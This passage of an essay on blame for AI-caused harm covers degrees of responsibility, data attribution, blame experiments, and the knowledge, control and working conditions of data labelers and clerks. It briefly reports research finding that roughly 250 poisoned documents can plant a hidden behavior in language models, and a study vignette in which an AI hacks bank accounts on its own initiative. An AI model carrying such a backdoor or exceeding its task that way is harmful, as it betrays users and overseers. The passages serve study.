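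Chockler and Halpern address this by letting the calculation use what a person *should* have believed. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Given what the doctor believed, the degree of blame for the patient's death is 0. But if the danger was well documented, a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about it and measured the patient's blood pressure, and by that standard the degree of blame is high. Similarly, if the company had warned its labelers that people often rushed, a sensible labeler would have put the three chances at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the degree of blame would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. The formula does not specify which beliefs to use, and in a real dispute most of the argument would probably be about that.

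Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame" also omits intention and the options the person had. They chose to leave these out and accept that moral judgments need both. A labeler who misread a case and one who deliberately marked it wrong have the same degree of blame if they expected the same things of their colleagues. The term is therefore much narrower than the ordinary sense of being at fault. It measures how far someone could have expected their act to matter, which is one of the things a judgment of fault should consider.

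### Why the degrees do not add up to 1

These degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. When the labelers vote 2–1 for the wrong answer, the degrees total 2, and when they vote 3–0, the total is 1.5. Halpern says that the degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability. It measures how close one person came to deciding the outcome. Several people can be decisive at once, so one majority labeler's degree of 1 in a 2–1 vote does not reduce the other's.

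People who do want shares can use the *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory. The calculation starts with every labeler giving the right answer, then switches them one at a time to the answers they really gave, and repeats this for every possible order. A labeler's share is the fraction of orders in which their switch makes the majority wrong. When all three were wrong, the second switch always does this, and each labeler comes second in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3.

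| Vote for the wrong answer | Degree of responsibility of each person who was wrong | Sum of the degrees | Shapley share of each person who was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3–0 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| 100–99 | 1 | 100 | 1/100 |
| 199–0 | 1/100 | 1.99 | 1/199 |

The Shapley value distinguishes the 1–0 vote from the 100–99 vote, but the degree of responsibility does not. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) calculates how blameworthy a group is, then uses the Shapley value to divide that blame among its members, and proves that only this division has a certain set of desirable properties. However, *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) cautions that people who contribute more to a task may receive more of the blame. For example, a labeler who did half the work with average accuracy could receive about half the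 blame for the dataset's errors.

Shares of responsibility do not necessarily determine who should pay. Chockler and Halpern mention a principle of American tort law under which one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury. If rocks thrown by Suzy and Billy hit a $100 bottle at the same time and Billy has no money, the bottle's owner may be able to recover the full $100 from Suzy.

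### Tracing an output back to training data

To get from a wrong label to the patient, an investigator needs to know what the label did to the model. Methods that try to link a model's output to particular training examples go by the name of *data attribution*. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes their aim as estimating how a model's performance on some case would change if one example had not been in the training data. Writing D for the whole training set and z for the example, the quantity is

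(performance after training on D without z) − (performance after training on D).

Researchers could directly measure how much one training example affected a model's output by removing the example, retraining the model and comparing the two versions. Doing so for every example would take far too long. Without retraining, *influence functions* estimate how the model's parameters would have shifted if the example had counted slightly less during training, and how that shift would have changed the output.

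This is the counterfactual test again, and it has the same weakness. Suppose the clinic tool's training set contained 40 similar patients with chest pain, all wrongly marked routine. If one were removed, the model would learn much the same pattern from the other 39. Each label might therefore have an influence close to zero, even if the 40 together caused the low ranking.

One remedy is to estimate the effect of removing the whole group. Another is to use Shapley values for data, which average an example's effect over many smaller training sets, including some that contain few of the other 39. An exact calculation would require training a model on every subset of the data. Just 30 examples have more than a billion subsets, so researchers have to approximate.

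The methods are useful but not yet reliable enough to support an accusation. *Under the Influence* (November 2026) is the first systematic evaluation of influence functions as an attribution method for the main training stage of large language models. Earlier tests on data from that stage had not explicitly checked whether high-scoring examples had the relevant property. An example can score highly because it shares some other feature with the case in question. For the clinic's tool, a past case might score highly because the patient was the same age or the note used the same template, while the labels that trained the tool to overlook chest pain scored lower.

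Different methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. A company in a dispute with its labeling contractor would have a reason to do that. An investigator should at least ask which methods the company tried and whether they agreed.

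The most convincing check is to retrain the model without the suspect examples, but this is expensive. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of graphics processor time to validate its attributions this way, or almost eight months on a single processor. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a clinic or an injured patient probably could not.

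Even a perfect attribution method would identify a training example, not a person, so no one could trace the example to a person if the company had discarded the individual labels. For now, attribution scores are a good way to decide which training examples to read first, but they are weak evidence against any particular labeler.

### A small number of documents can matter

One person's contribution to a huge training set can matter if it is designed to plant a hidden behavior in the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents written for this purpose. They found that the number of documents needed was nearly the same for every model size. Earlier research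 had assumed that an attacker would need to control a percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model.

About 250 documents had a similar effect on all the models, even though the largest learned from more than 20 times as much ordinary data as the smallest. The researchers saw the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, the later stage of training that uses much of chatbot labelers' work.

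So the fraction of the data that someone supplied is a poor guide to how much they mattered. Someone who designed a tiny part of a training set to change the model cannot use its size as an excuse. But the finding does not carry over to honest mistakes. The documents were consistent with one another and had a purpose, whereas careless errors often point in different directions and partly cancel out. Forty labelers who all misread the same instruction fall in between, since their mistakes are consistent but unplanned.

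### How observers judge cause and blame

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the degree-of-responsibility measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. Halpern adds that, according to later experiments, people also consider how many ways an act could have become decisive. When AI is involved, observers also consider who intended the harm and who was free to act otherwise.

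Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies with British and American participants. Everyone read a short story in which a user gave an AI system an instruction, the system hacked into bank accounts, and people lost money. Participants then rated, on separate scales from 0 to 100, how much each party had caused the loss and how much blame it deserved.

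In a study by Carro and Lagnado, participants rated how much a user and an AI had each caused a loss. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack the accounts, the AI's average rating was 79.5 and the user's was 50.9. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, the user's average was 82 and the AI's was 62.2. Their blame ratings in that case were further apart, at 86.7 for the user and 47.4 for the AI. When an AI instead told a human to hack the accounts and the human did it, participants again blamed the human more. They seem to have seen the AI as less able to refuse.

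One study added the AI's developer to the scenario, who had either ignored worrying test results or never run the tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both cases, despite the developer's distance from the hacking. They rated the user as less of a cause than participants in the earlier version had, most clearly when the user had asked only for money. The AI's ratings hardly changed. In another study, splitting the AI into a language model and a separate tool that carried out its plans cut the user's causal rating from 50.9 to 25 when the user had asked only for money, although participants had not been told to divide a fixed amount of causation.

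This suggests that judgments of an input preparer depend partly on who else the story mentions. If an account of the clinic's failure names the clerk and the nurse but not whoever wrote the labeling instructions, readers may judge the clerk and nurse more harshly. Carro and Lagnado did not test this. The user in their study typed the text that the AI acted on, but was in charge of the task rather than preparing data for others to use.

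Two experiments from 2026 are closer to clinical practice. In *In the loop, out of sync*, 780 people read about a hospital whose AI triage system wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died. They rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse operating it, the hospital IT staff who had designed it and the board that had commissioned it.

In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse had to approve each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. The first two arrangements produced very similar ratings. Ratings for the nurse, the IT staff and the board differed significantly when the nurse had no control, and the effect was largest for the nurse. Ratings of the AI were practically the same in all three arrangements.

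The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system responded to the reasons that its human overseers would consider decisive, and whether its behavior could be traced to someone who understood it. This made no detectable difference to how participants rated the nurse, but it affected how they rated the IT staff and the board. The researchers call the impact pronounced, although their effect sizes (partial eta-squared of 0.021 and 0.034) correspond to only about 2% and 3% of the relevant variation. Bad design apparently led participants to put somewhat more blame on the IT staff and the board without blaming the nurse less, much as the moral crumple zone would predict. But the story included no clerk, referring doctor or labeler, so participants could not blame anyone who had prepared the data.

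*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found that people blame AI systems, their designers and their users for different reasons. Across three studies with 1,153 participants, simple explanations from the AI did not change how much blame anyone received. When an explanation was openly discriminatory, for example by citing race or gender, participants blamed the designers and users more, but not the AI. Unfairness mostly affected how much they blamed designers, while harmfulness mostly affected how much they blamed users. Blame for the AI depended mainly on whether the participant thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Biased labels could easily have caused the biased decisions in such stories, but participants could not assign any blame to labelers.

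In two experiments reported in *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, Schoenherr and Thomson (2024) asked university students about failures of automation. The students' ratings of responsibility for operators, developers and AI added up to more than 100%, which Schoenherr and Thomson take as a sign that the students' judgments were not wholly rational. That follows only if responsibility is a fixed quantity to be shared out. On Chockler and Halpern's account, the total should exceed 100% when more than one party was decisive, so the students may have been answering a different question from the one the researchers intended.

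A scale can also force people to divide responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) used sliders with an employee at one end and a teammate at the other, so that more responsibility for one meant less for the other. In one study, 602 people read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. Some read that the team had mistakenly put wrong file numbers on applications, which forced colleagues to work overtime. These participants gave the employee an average of 65 out of 100 when the teammate was an AI system and 54 when it was another person. The results were similar for participants who read about a more serious wrong, in which the team falsified clients' financial information.

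Of these experiments, this one was the closest to data entry. Nothing in the story indicated which team member had made the mistake, so the 11-point difference came from the type of teammate alone. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, which statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. In related studies, people shifted responsibility in the same direction even when they imagined themselves as the employee. A clerk whose tablet has an AI-enhanced keyboard might therefore take more of the blame for a wrong entry than one who shares the work with a colleague. But the researchers did not preregister the studies, and a file number error that causes overtime is very different from an omitted symptom that causes an injury.

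*Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems* (Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2023) examines whom people blame outside experiments, using 1,342 tweets about well-known incidents, including the Uber crash and Amazon's biased hiring algorithm, and comparable incidents without AI. Of the 563 tweets that held someone or something responsible, 180 named the algorithm, the most common target, while 44 named developers and six (1%) named the data the AI had learned from. The researchers' list of ten targets did not include the people who had prepared that data.

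People who have time to think about AI seem to mention data more often. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, participants discussing its effects on society most often placed responsibility on the data. One developer objected that engineers cannot shut their eyes and say "data in, data out." The objection also applies to outside observers. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that public blame of AI can help show where a system of people and machines has failed. Such blame can hardly direct attention to labelers and clerks if the public does not know they are involved.

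One experiment, *Blame the Bot?*, included an "AI trainer," a role that may overlap with labeling. In it, 224 people read about racially biased hiring decisions made by either a human or an AI, and rated how much they blamed the decision-maker, society and the trainer. They blamed the human more than the AI, but they blamed the trainer more when the AI had made the decision. "AI trainer" could mean an engineer as easily as a labeler, so the result shows only that people are willing to blame whoever trained the software.

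None of these researchers asked specifically about labelers or data-entry workers, so it is still unknown whether people blame a clerk as readily as they blame a nurse or a pilot. The hospital story would be a good way to test this. Researchers could add a clerk who left out a symptom and labelers whose instructions had not mentioned it, then compare the ratings of the nurse and the board with those from the original version.

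## Knowledge and control: what data labelers can be blamed for

Experiments could show whether people blame labelers, but not whether labelers deserve blame. That depends largely on two of Porter and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility: the person could reasonably have foreseen the consequences (the *knowledge condition*) and could have acted otherwise (the *control condition*).

Knowledge and control both come in degrees. A labeler may know that the labels are for a medical product without knowing that the product will rank patients, and may be allowed to skip a case but not to add a category.

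As Thompson argued, ignorance excuses people only when it is innocent. Suppose the second page of the clinic tool's labeling instructions said that chest pain is always urgent. One labeler never received that page, and another received it but did not read it. Both marked a case of chest pain as routine without knowing the rule. Only the labeler who did not read the page is at fault, because that ignorance came from an earlier choice.

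An investigator can tell the two apart by looking for an earlier moment when the labeler could have found out, and asking whether it was fair to expect the labeler to do so. It is fair to expect labelers to read a page that the company pays them to read, but not to chase an answer through two contractors without pay.

### The argument that labelers are mostly excused

The case for excusing labelers runs as follows:

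1. Labelers do not choose the categories or write the instructions.
2. They do not know what the labels are for.
3. They risk their pay or their work if they object.
4. People are not to blame for a harm that they could not reasonably have foreseen or avoided.
5. Therefore, labelers are mostly not to blame for the harm that their labels help to cause.

Premises 1 and 3 concern control, and premise 2 concerns knowledge. All three are factual claims whose truth may vary by workplace. They also describe labelers who followed the company's instructions, so the argument does little to excuse those who ignored them.

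### Who chooses the categories

Fieldwork from before the release of ChatGPT supports premise 1. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang 2020) draws on observations at two labeling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and 24 interviews with labelers, managers, engineers and others. In one Sofia project, a Spanish client sent photographs of damaged cars. The labelers picked the damaged part from a list, drew a polygon around the damage, and classified its type and severity. The client had supplied the list, the step-by-step instructions and the software, so labelers could decide where the damage ended but not which kinds of damage counted. If they interpreted the images differently, the company called "alignment meetings" to make their answers uniform.

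A project in Buenos Aires was an exception because the potential client, who wanted a count of vehicles in gas station video, left the categories to the labeling team. The team started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as they appeared. They wondered whether an ambulance needed its own category, and several worried about not knowing what the client expected. "We are not really used to this kind of ambiguity," one reviewer said. If the categories had later caused trouble, the labelers would have shared responsibility with the team leader and the quality analyst who approved the additions.

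In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) analyzed 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, mostly with workers at an Argentine outsourcing company and on three platforms operating in Venezuela. They concluded that buyers used the instructions to impose ready-made ways of sorting data, mainly for profit. Some workers received instructions in a language other than their own, so they used Google Translate or relied on Spanish guides colleagues had written. A labeler who follows a bad machine translation has made a mistake, but most of the fault lies with whoever sent instructions the labeler could not read.

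Miceli and Posada found the Venezuelan workers through social media groups and referrals, so their results cannot show how common these arrangements are. But Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) describe the same hierarchy in *Reimagining Data Work*, where they write that small groups of researchers and AI practitioners create most labeling schemes and others tend to accept them as indisputable. They instead held workshops in which journalists and activists, who knew what the dataset was for, labeled news reports about the killing of women and discussed the labels together. People who work this way have more say over the result, so they have less of an excuse if it is bad.

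Labelers can also have less control when they check a model's answers instead of producing their own. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labeling, published between 2020 and 2025 in seven research venues, and describes a shift toward this kind of work. Labelers who check answers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the mental effort of disagreeing. A labeler who approves a wrong suggestion could have rejected it, but if approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation, whoever designed the screen made the mistake more likely.

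Premise 1 is therefore true of most of the labelers researchers have studied. This excuses them for bad categories, but not for choosing the wrong answer when the right one was available and the instructions were clear.

### What happens to a labeler who disagrees

A labeler who thinks the instructions are wrong can still give a different answer. Suppose two of the clinic tool's labelers mark a case of chest pain as routine because the instructions suggest that label, and the third marks it as urgent. The third labeler is right but is outvoted. If the company scores labelers by how often they agree with one another, the correct answer will also lower the third labeler's score.

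*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) notes that some teams merge labels by averaging the answers or letting an expert choose between them, instead of by voting. The result is still a single "gold" label, with no record of who disagreed or why. Some of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed merged labels even though they believed the cases were truly ambiguous, because the next step of their project needed one answer for each case.

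Munir and colleagues see this as a failure of institutions rather than of labelers. They argue that majority voting treats disagreement as noise and tends to silence minority groups. One of their examples is Jury Learning, a method that lets developers choose whose judgments count. Changing the makeup of the "jury" changed 14% of decisions about whether content was toxic.

This criticism fits some tasks better than others. People can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is offensive, and a vote hides that disagreement. But whether chest pain needs urgent attention is mostly a medical question, and two labelers who get it wrong are not offering a valuable perspective. Even so, the third labeler's answer was useful evidence that the instructions had a gap, and the company discarded it.

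Votes on a label don't capture all the disagreement among workers. According to Munir and colleagues, the threat of non-payment leads workers to suppress their own view and guess "what the requester wants." When three workers give the same label, an investigator who has only the labels cannot tell whether they agreed or made the same guess about what would get them paid.

Companies could ask labelers for their reasons. Arzberger and colleagues had 30 crowd workers, people who take small paid tasks online, judge the fairness of short texts and explain what in their own background had shaped each judgment. The exercise encouraged them to slow down, consider other people's perspectives and recognize the limits of their own knowledge. But two rounds of labeling took an average of 32 minutes, which would be too slow for most large datasets. A company could save time by asking for reasons only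 when labelers disagree. If it doesn't ask even then, it has little reason to complain that nobody told it about the problem.

### What labelers know

The Sofia project also supports premise 2. Ali, a labeler who briefed the others and reviewed their work daily, did not know what the client planned to build. The company's founder believed it was an app for reporting car damage to insurers, but was not certain. Miceli and colleagues found that many labelers in Sofia, and some in Buenos Aires, knew little about how AI companies would use their work.

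Ali said he did not ask about such things, since the instructions usually contained everything the team needed. He could have asked the founder, so his ignorance was partly a choice. It still seems innocent, because nothing about photographs of dented cars suggested a danger he should look into.

The clinic's labelers, by contrast, read descriptions of patients and mark each one "urgent" or "routine", so they can guess that a wrong label might hurt a patient, even if they don't know the name of the clinic or the product. The knowledge condition requires only that they could have foreseen harm of roughly that kind. Premise 2 is therefore weaker for medical data than for many other kinds, because the material gives labelers a reason to be careful.

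Secrecy further up the chain makes it harder to learn more. In March 2026 SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit research center, published a map of the companies that supply labeling and similar work to large technology firms. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva counted at least 30 such intermediaries for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia combined. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva relied on public sources and warns the list is probably incomplete. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which labeling services they used for their models.

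Amazon also recommends labeling suppliers to its cloud customers. According to its promotional materials, it checks the suppliers' cybersecurity and technology controls, and whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. A labeler who signs one can still know what the work is for, but may be barred from describing a doubtful case to an outside expert or warning the public. The Spanish client similarly asked Miceli and colleagues not to publish its labels, which it regarded as a strategic advantage.

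The SOMO map supports premise 2 only indirectly, since it shows what the public cannot find out, not what labelers have been able to find out. Some labelers know whom they are working for. For *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a Kenyan woman identified as Grace. Grace worked for the outsourcing company Sama, using Meta's own software to work on Meta's AI products. But knowing that Meta was the buyer gave her little influence over what it did with the data.

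### What it costs to object

There is strong evidence for premise 3 on labelers' dependence, but less on what happens when they question a label. Miceli and Posada found warnings of bans and non-payment in instruction documents and concluded that poverty left workers with little choice but to obey. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The data-production dispositif*, a short account of the same research, adds that the labeling software gave workers no way to send feedback to clients. Weak legal protection worsens workers' position. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), a comparison of Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela, cites earlier findings that platforms could impose rules that favored them while workers turned to family and neighbors for support.

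On many platforms, a worker earns money for a task only if the client approves the result. Clients can misuse this power unintentionally. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study of managers who treated low agreement between labelers as proof of error and refused to pay many of them. Disagreement on that scale more likely meant that the instructions were unclear or the data did not contain the answer. The labelers lost money for somebody else's mistake, and others who heard about it would have good reason to give the expected answer.

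Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, examined conditions at Sama's sites in Kenya and Uganda. It gave the company 3 out of 10, down from 5 in 2023. Sama paid above the legal minimum wage and on time, but it offered no permanent contracts, even after several years of work. Workers also said that meeting targets and correcting earlier tasks could fall outside their paid hours. If so, a labeler who went back to fix a doubtful label might have done it without pay. After Fairwork raised this, Sama changed its overtime policy to count such work as paid time.

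The score should be read with some caution because Sama did not grant access to its sites or approve a company-wide survey. Fairwork instead recruited 32 current and recent workers through its own contacts and a public call, and did not aim for a representative sample. A missing point means only that Fairwork lacked enough evidence to award it. Scale AI, another labeling company, told SOMO that Fairwork's evaluations were "overly subjective in key areas" and that Scale AI's workers choose when and how much they work.

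Events at Sama in 2026 show how vulnerable such workers can be. In February a Swedish newspaper reported that Meta's camera glasses were capturing intimate footage. Grace told Arends that managers then looked for whoever had leaked the information and threatened to "deal with" them. In April, after Meta gave notice that it was ending its engagement in Nairobi, Sama announced that it was laying off more than 1,000 people. Neither company responded to Arends's request for comment. Silva cites media reports that workers in the United States who were improving Google's Gemini models lost their jobs after complaining about pay and conditions.

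Neither case involved a labeler who said a category was wrong. A manager who punishes a complaint about wages or a leak to the press might still welcome a question about chest pain. But labelers who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may not want to risk asking, especially if they have no protected channel for raising concerns.

How much this fear excuses a labeler depends on what they could lose and what harm they can foresee. It would be unreasonable to expect someone to risk a month's income over a doubtful category of car damage. But a labeler who knew that an instruction would send people with heart attacks to the back of a queue could reasonably be expected to at least ask a question or skip a case. Premises 2 and 3 therefore reinforce each other, because the less a company tells its labelers about how the data will be used, the less reason they have to risk objecting.

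### Random answers and unauthorized chatbots

None of this excuses a labeler who clicks through cases without reading them. That labeler controls the answers, and anyone paid to label carefully knows that someone will rely on the result, even without knowing what the product is. The labeler is at fault for the false labels, but blame for the patient's injury is less certain because it depends on how clearly the cases suggested that patients could be hurt.

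Low pay may reduce a labeler's fault. Munir and colleagues point out that paying by the task rewards quick, generic answers. If labelers can earn minimum wage only by spending four seconds on each case, whoever set the rate has ensured that those who work carefully will earn much less. But a labeler who invented answers when they could have declined the task has done something worse than work too fast.

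It is also easy to accuse an honest labeler of cheating. Harvey and colleagues found a large body of research on workers who try to cheat at labeling tasks, but the people they interviewed more often described honest mistakes caused by fatigue or by shortcuts, such as judging the mood of a text by its keywords. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper on people's rankings of chatbot answers, likewise argues that labelers' judgment can change as they work. A run of bad labels at the end of a long shift may look like random clicking when the cause is exhaustion.

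One way to investigate is to show a labeler the same case again later. Someone with an unusual but sincere view will tend to repeat it, while someone who clicks at random will often change the answer. Companies and researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a major archive of language research reported such a check.

Some labelers pass the work to a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid crowd workers to write text. Forty-four of those 100 said they had seen chatbot-written answers in their data. Two earlier studies suggested that roughly a third of crowd workers used chatbots for writing tasks. These figures may not apply to labelers who only choose between categories. Also, researchers who were worried about the problem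 were probably more likely to answer the survey.

A labeler who uses a chatbot despite a clear rule against it has both knowledge and control. Using a chatbot can also defeat the purpose of having labelers vote. If all three of the clinic tool's labelers ask the same chatbot about chest pain, the company pays for three opinions but gets only the chatbot's, which may be wrong.

But many workers may not have broken a clear rule. Going by the survey's percentages, only 21 of the 44 researchers who had seen chatbot text had warned workers about using it. Respondents also disagreed about acceptable use. Of the 120 who commented, 14 said that it was never acceptable, while 61 would allow it in some circumstances, such as polishing grammar. Nine of the original 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey. A worker who used a chatbot to correct their grammar, when nobody had told them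 not to, has done little or nothing wrong.

AI use is also hard to prove. The researchers mostly relied on signs such as an AI-like style or an unusually fast answer, and Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human text from AI-assisted text in this kind of work. Even so, 17 of the 44 researchers rejected submissions and seven withheld payment, and some of the people they penalized may have written every word themselves.

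### Experts who know the use

The argument for excusing labelers is weakest when they are well-paid experts. Suppose the company had hired three emergency doctors at their usual rates and told them that their labels would train a tool to rank patients. They would know what harm a wrong label could do, and they could turn down the work without losing their livelihood. They would know that chest pain can be an emergency, even if the instructions didn't say so. If they marked such cases as routine without comment, having followed the instructions would be a poor excuse.

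The doctors' responsibility would still have limits. They would not decide how the company merged their answers, how it trained the model or whether a nurse would check the ranking. Some cases might also lack the information needed for a confident answer. A doctor should then say so rather than guess, and the company should provide a way to record it.

Experts may also lack the relevant knowledge. Munir and colleagues describe research in which academic and clinical experts often overestimated how much people with intellectual disabilities would understand of texts simplified for them. An expert who overlooks the limits of their field may be innocently ignorant, but not if they ignored a warning about those limits.

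Many of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had both labeled data and managed labeling projects, often for their own research. They knew the purpose of the project and could change the instructions. None of the three factual premises would usually apply to someone in that position, so any excuse would have to depend on the particular mistake, for example that the case was impossible to judge.

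### "Don't blame the annotator"

A stronger argument is that it is a mistake to treat labelers as the source of biased data at all. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) includes an earlier article that Ferrara wrote with J. M. Alvarez and others, with a section called "Don't blame the data, don't blame the annotator." Ferrara, Alvarez and their colleagues argue that bias can enter at any stage of building an AI system, so cleaning the data will not remove all of it. They attribute much of the bias in the data itself to the people who design the task, which other researchers have called "instruction bias." They also endorse a proposal to stop talking about "annotator bias" and look instead at working conditions, including low pay, surveillance and the limited ability to ask questions.

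The argument is persuasive for errors that many labelers share. If dozens of people mark chest pain as routine, the instructions are a much more likely cause than dozens of separate failures. The argument also helps prevent vague charges of "annotator error."

However, when two labelers receive the same instructions under the same conditions and give different answers, the cause must be something about the labelers or the moment. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites research in which labelers' beliefs and identities affected which messages they marked as toxic. This is a kind of annotator bias, but not necessarily a fault, because people cannot judge offensive language without drawing on their own experience.

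Some labelers still make what Harvey and colleagues call "error": they fail to follow clear instructions that they had the time and ability to follow. Those labelers are responsible for the resulting labels, whatever their working conditions. Ferrara and the others give good reasons to examine the task before the worker, but those reasons don't justify ignoring what the worker did.

### Who inherits the blame

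Excusing a labeler does not automatically make someone else blameworthy, because that person must also have had knowledge and control. The likely candidates differ in how much of each they had.

The person who wrote the instructions chose the categories and usually knew the purpose of the data. If the instructions left out chest pain because the writer never consulted a doctor, the writer is at fault for not knowing to include it. Disagreement between labelers could also have revealed the omission, and a writer who merged their votes without looking at the cases they disagreed on passed up an easy chance to find it. The writer is less to blame if a client dictated the instructions and refused to discuss them.

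Blame passes to the manager when the instructions were adequate but the conditions made mistakes likely. Managers set targets, see how fast people work and decide whether to punish those who disagree. But they may have to answer to a powerful client. Google accounted for about 30% of the labeling company Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024, according to Silva. A manager at such a supplier can cite dependence as an excuse, as a labeler can, but the manager has more information and usually more room to negotiate.

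The buyer often has the most knowledge and control. It knows what it will use the labels for, and it can change the price and the deadline. Silva argues that large technology firms should take full responsibility for conditions across their supply chains. This claim is about how firms treat workers. A buyer can be blamed for bad labels only if the conditions made such errors likely and the buyer could have found that out.

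Companies tend to discuss employment instead. Arends reports that Meta described Sama as the workers' employer, while Sama pointed to its compliance with Kenyan law. Who employs the workers matters for wages and redundancy pay, but it does not determine who could have foreseen a rushed label. Silva found no indication that Amazon's screening of labeling suppliers covers working conditions. A buyer that can check whether a supplier's workers have signed non-disclosure agreements can also ask how long they get for each case, so it has a poor excuse for not knowing if it never asks.

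## Carelessness: wrong entries and unguarded inputs

Ignorance and lack of control excuse many labelers, but they are weaker excuses for a clerk who knows that a triage tool will read the record, or for an engineer who decides what an AI system may do with messages from strangers. If such people cause harm unintentionally, their blame usually depends on whether they were negligent. *Negligence* means failing to take the care that a reasonable person in the same role would take against a foreseeable harm.

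The role matters because it determines what someone ought to know. The clinic's clerk should know that the tool and the nurse both rely on the symptoms in the record, but does not need to know which symptoms suggest a heart attack. How much care is reasonable also depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, and on how much work it would take to prevent. Suppose the clerk takes 20 seconds to reread a record and catches a missing symptom once in every 300 records. Each omission caught then takes 100 minutes of rereading. That would be wasteful for a mailing list, but it seems reasonable when an omission could send a sick patient to the back of the queue.

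A slip is a single lapse by someone who is usually careful. For example, a clerk who rereads every record might once type "no chest pain" instead of "new chest pain" and miss the error. A careless practice is a habit that makes mistakes likely, such as copying the symptoms from a patient's last visit into the new record. Slips usually deserve little blame, because reasonable people make them. But a clerk who clicks past a software warning that two entries contradict each other deserves more blame, because the warning was a good reason to look again.

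The clerk's carelessness is also separate from the clinic's. Clerks cannot predict which record they will get wrong, but a clinic that handles thousands of records can be sure that some will contain mistakes. If it has no way of catching them, the clinic may be careless even when the clerk's slip is excusable.

### Wrong and missing entries

People often record data for AI systems on top of their main job. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who built AI for fields such as health, farming and road safety in India, the United States and four African countries. A health care developer in India said doctors had been unwilling to run a test for as long as the AI required. Almost 25–30% of the recordings lasted less than ten minutes and were useless for the analysis.

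The figure is one developer's estimate of short recordings, not false entries, so it is little evidence of how often clerks mistype facts. But a quarter of the recordings is too many to be occasional slips, so the doctors were stopping early out of habit.

Whether the habit was careless depends on what the doctors knew. The developer's team had to explain to them why the length mattered, so some probably thought a short recording was good enough. The developers knew it wasn't, and could have told the doctors at the start or made the software reject short recordings. The doctors had less of an excuse once they had heard the explanation.

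A wildlife researcher in the United States described a similar problem with a GPS app. Field workers often forgot to reset it, so it recorded their position every hour instead of every five minutes, which made the data useless for the researcher's model. Forgetting once would be a slip, but if people keep forgetting the same setting, whoever chose the app should change it or add a reminder.

Pay and time also affect how carefully people record data. A community health worker in India told one founder that the salary was 3,000 rupees a month whether the data was good or bad. The worker had once collected good data, received no raise, and stopped making the effort. This was careless, but the employer had good reason to expect it. Another interviewee pointed out that when a clinician spends a lot of time typing in data instead of attending to the patient, "that has a human cost." Keeping careful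 records can take time away from patients, so an employer that wants good records and good care has to provide enough time for both.

Sambasivan and colleagues heard of few projects that trained the people collecting the data. In one that did, the software showed workers the quality of their data as they collected it, and they became more conscious of quality. The clinic could similarly add a required question about chest pain to its form. If the clerk then entered "no" without asking the patient, the fault would clearly be the clerk's.

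### Photographs for face-recognition searches

Police officers also prepare inputs when they use face recognition to identify a suspect. An officer submits a *probe image*, a picture of the unknown person, and the software returns the most similar faces from a database of, for example, mugshots or driver's license photos.

In 2017 a security camera in a New York drugstore recorded a man reportedly stealing beer. The picture was pixelated and showed only part of his face, and a search with it produced no useful matches. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so detectives searched with a photo of Harrelson instead. They chose a candidate from the results, and police eventually made an arrest.

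The same unit edited other probe images, and in one case detectives pasted a stranger's lips over a suspect's open mouth. Several other US police departments allowed searches with artists' sketches, although such searches rarely work. In 2013, researchers used sketches to search 10,000 photos with a commercial program, and the right person appeared in the top 200 results less than 7% of the time.

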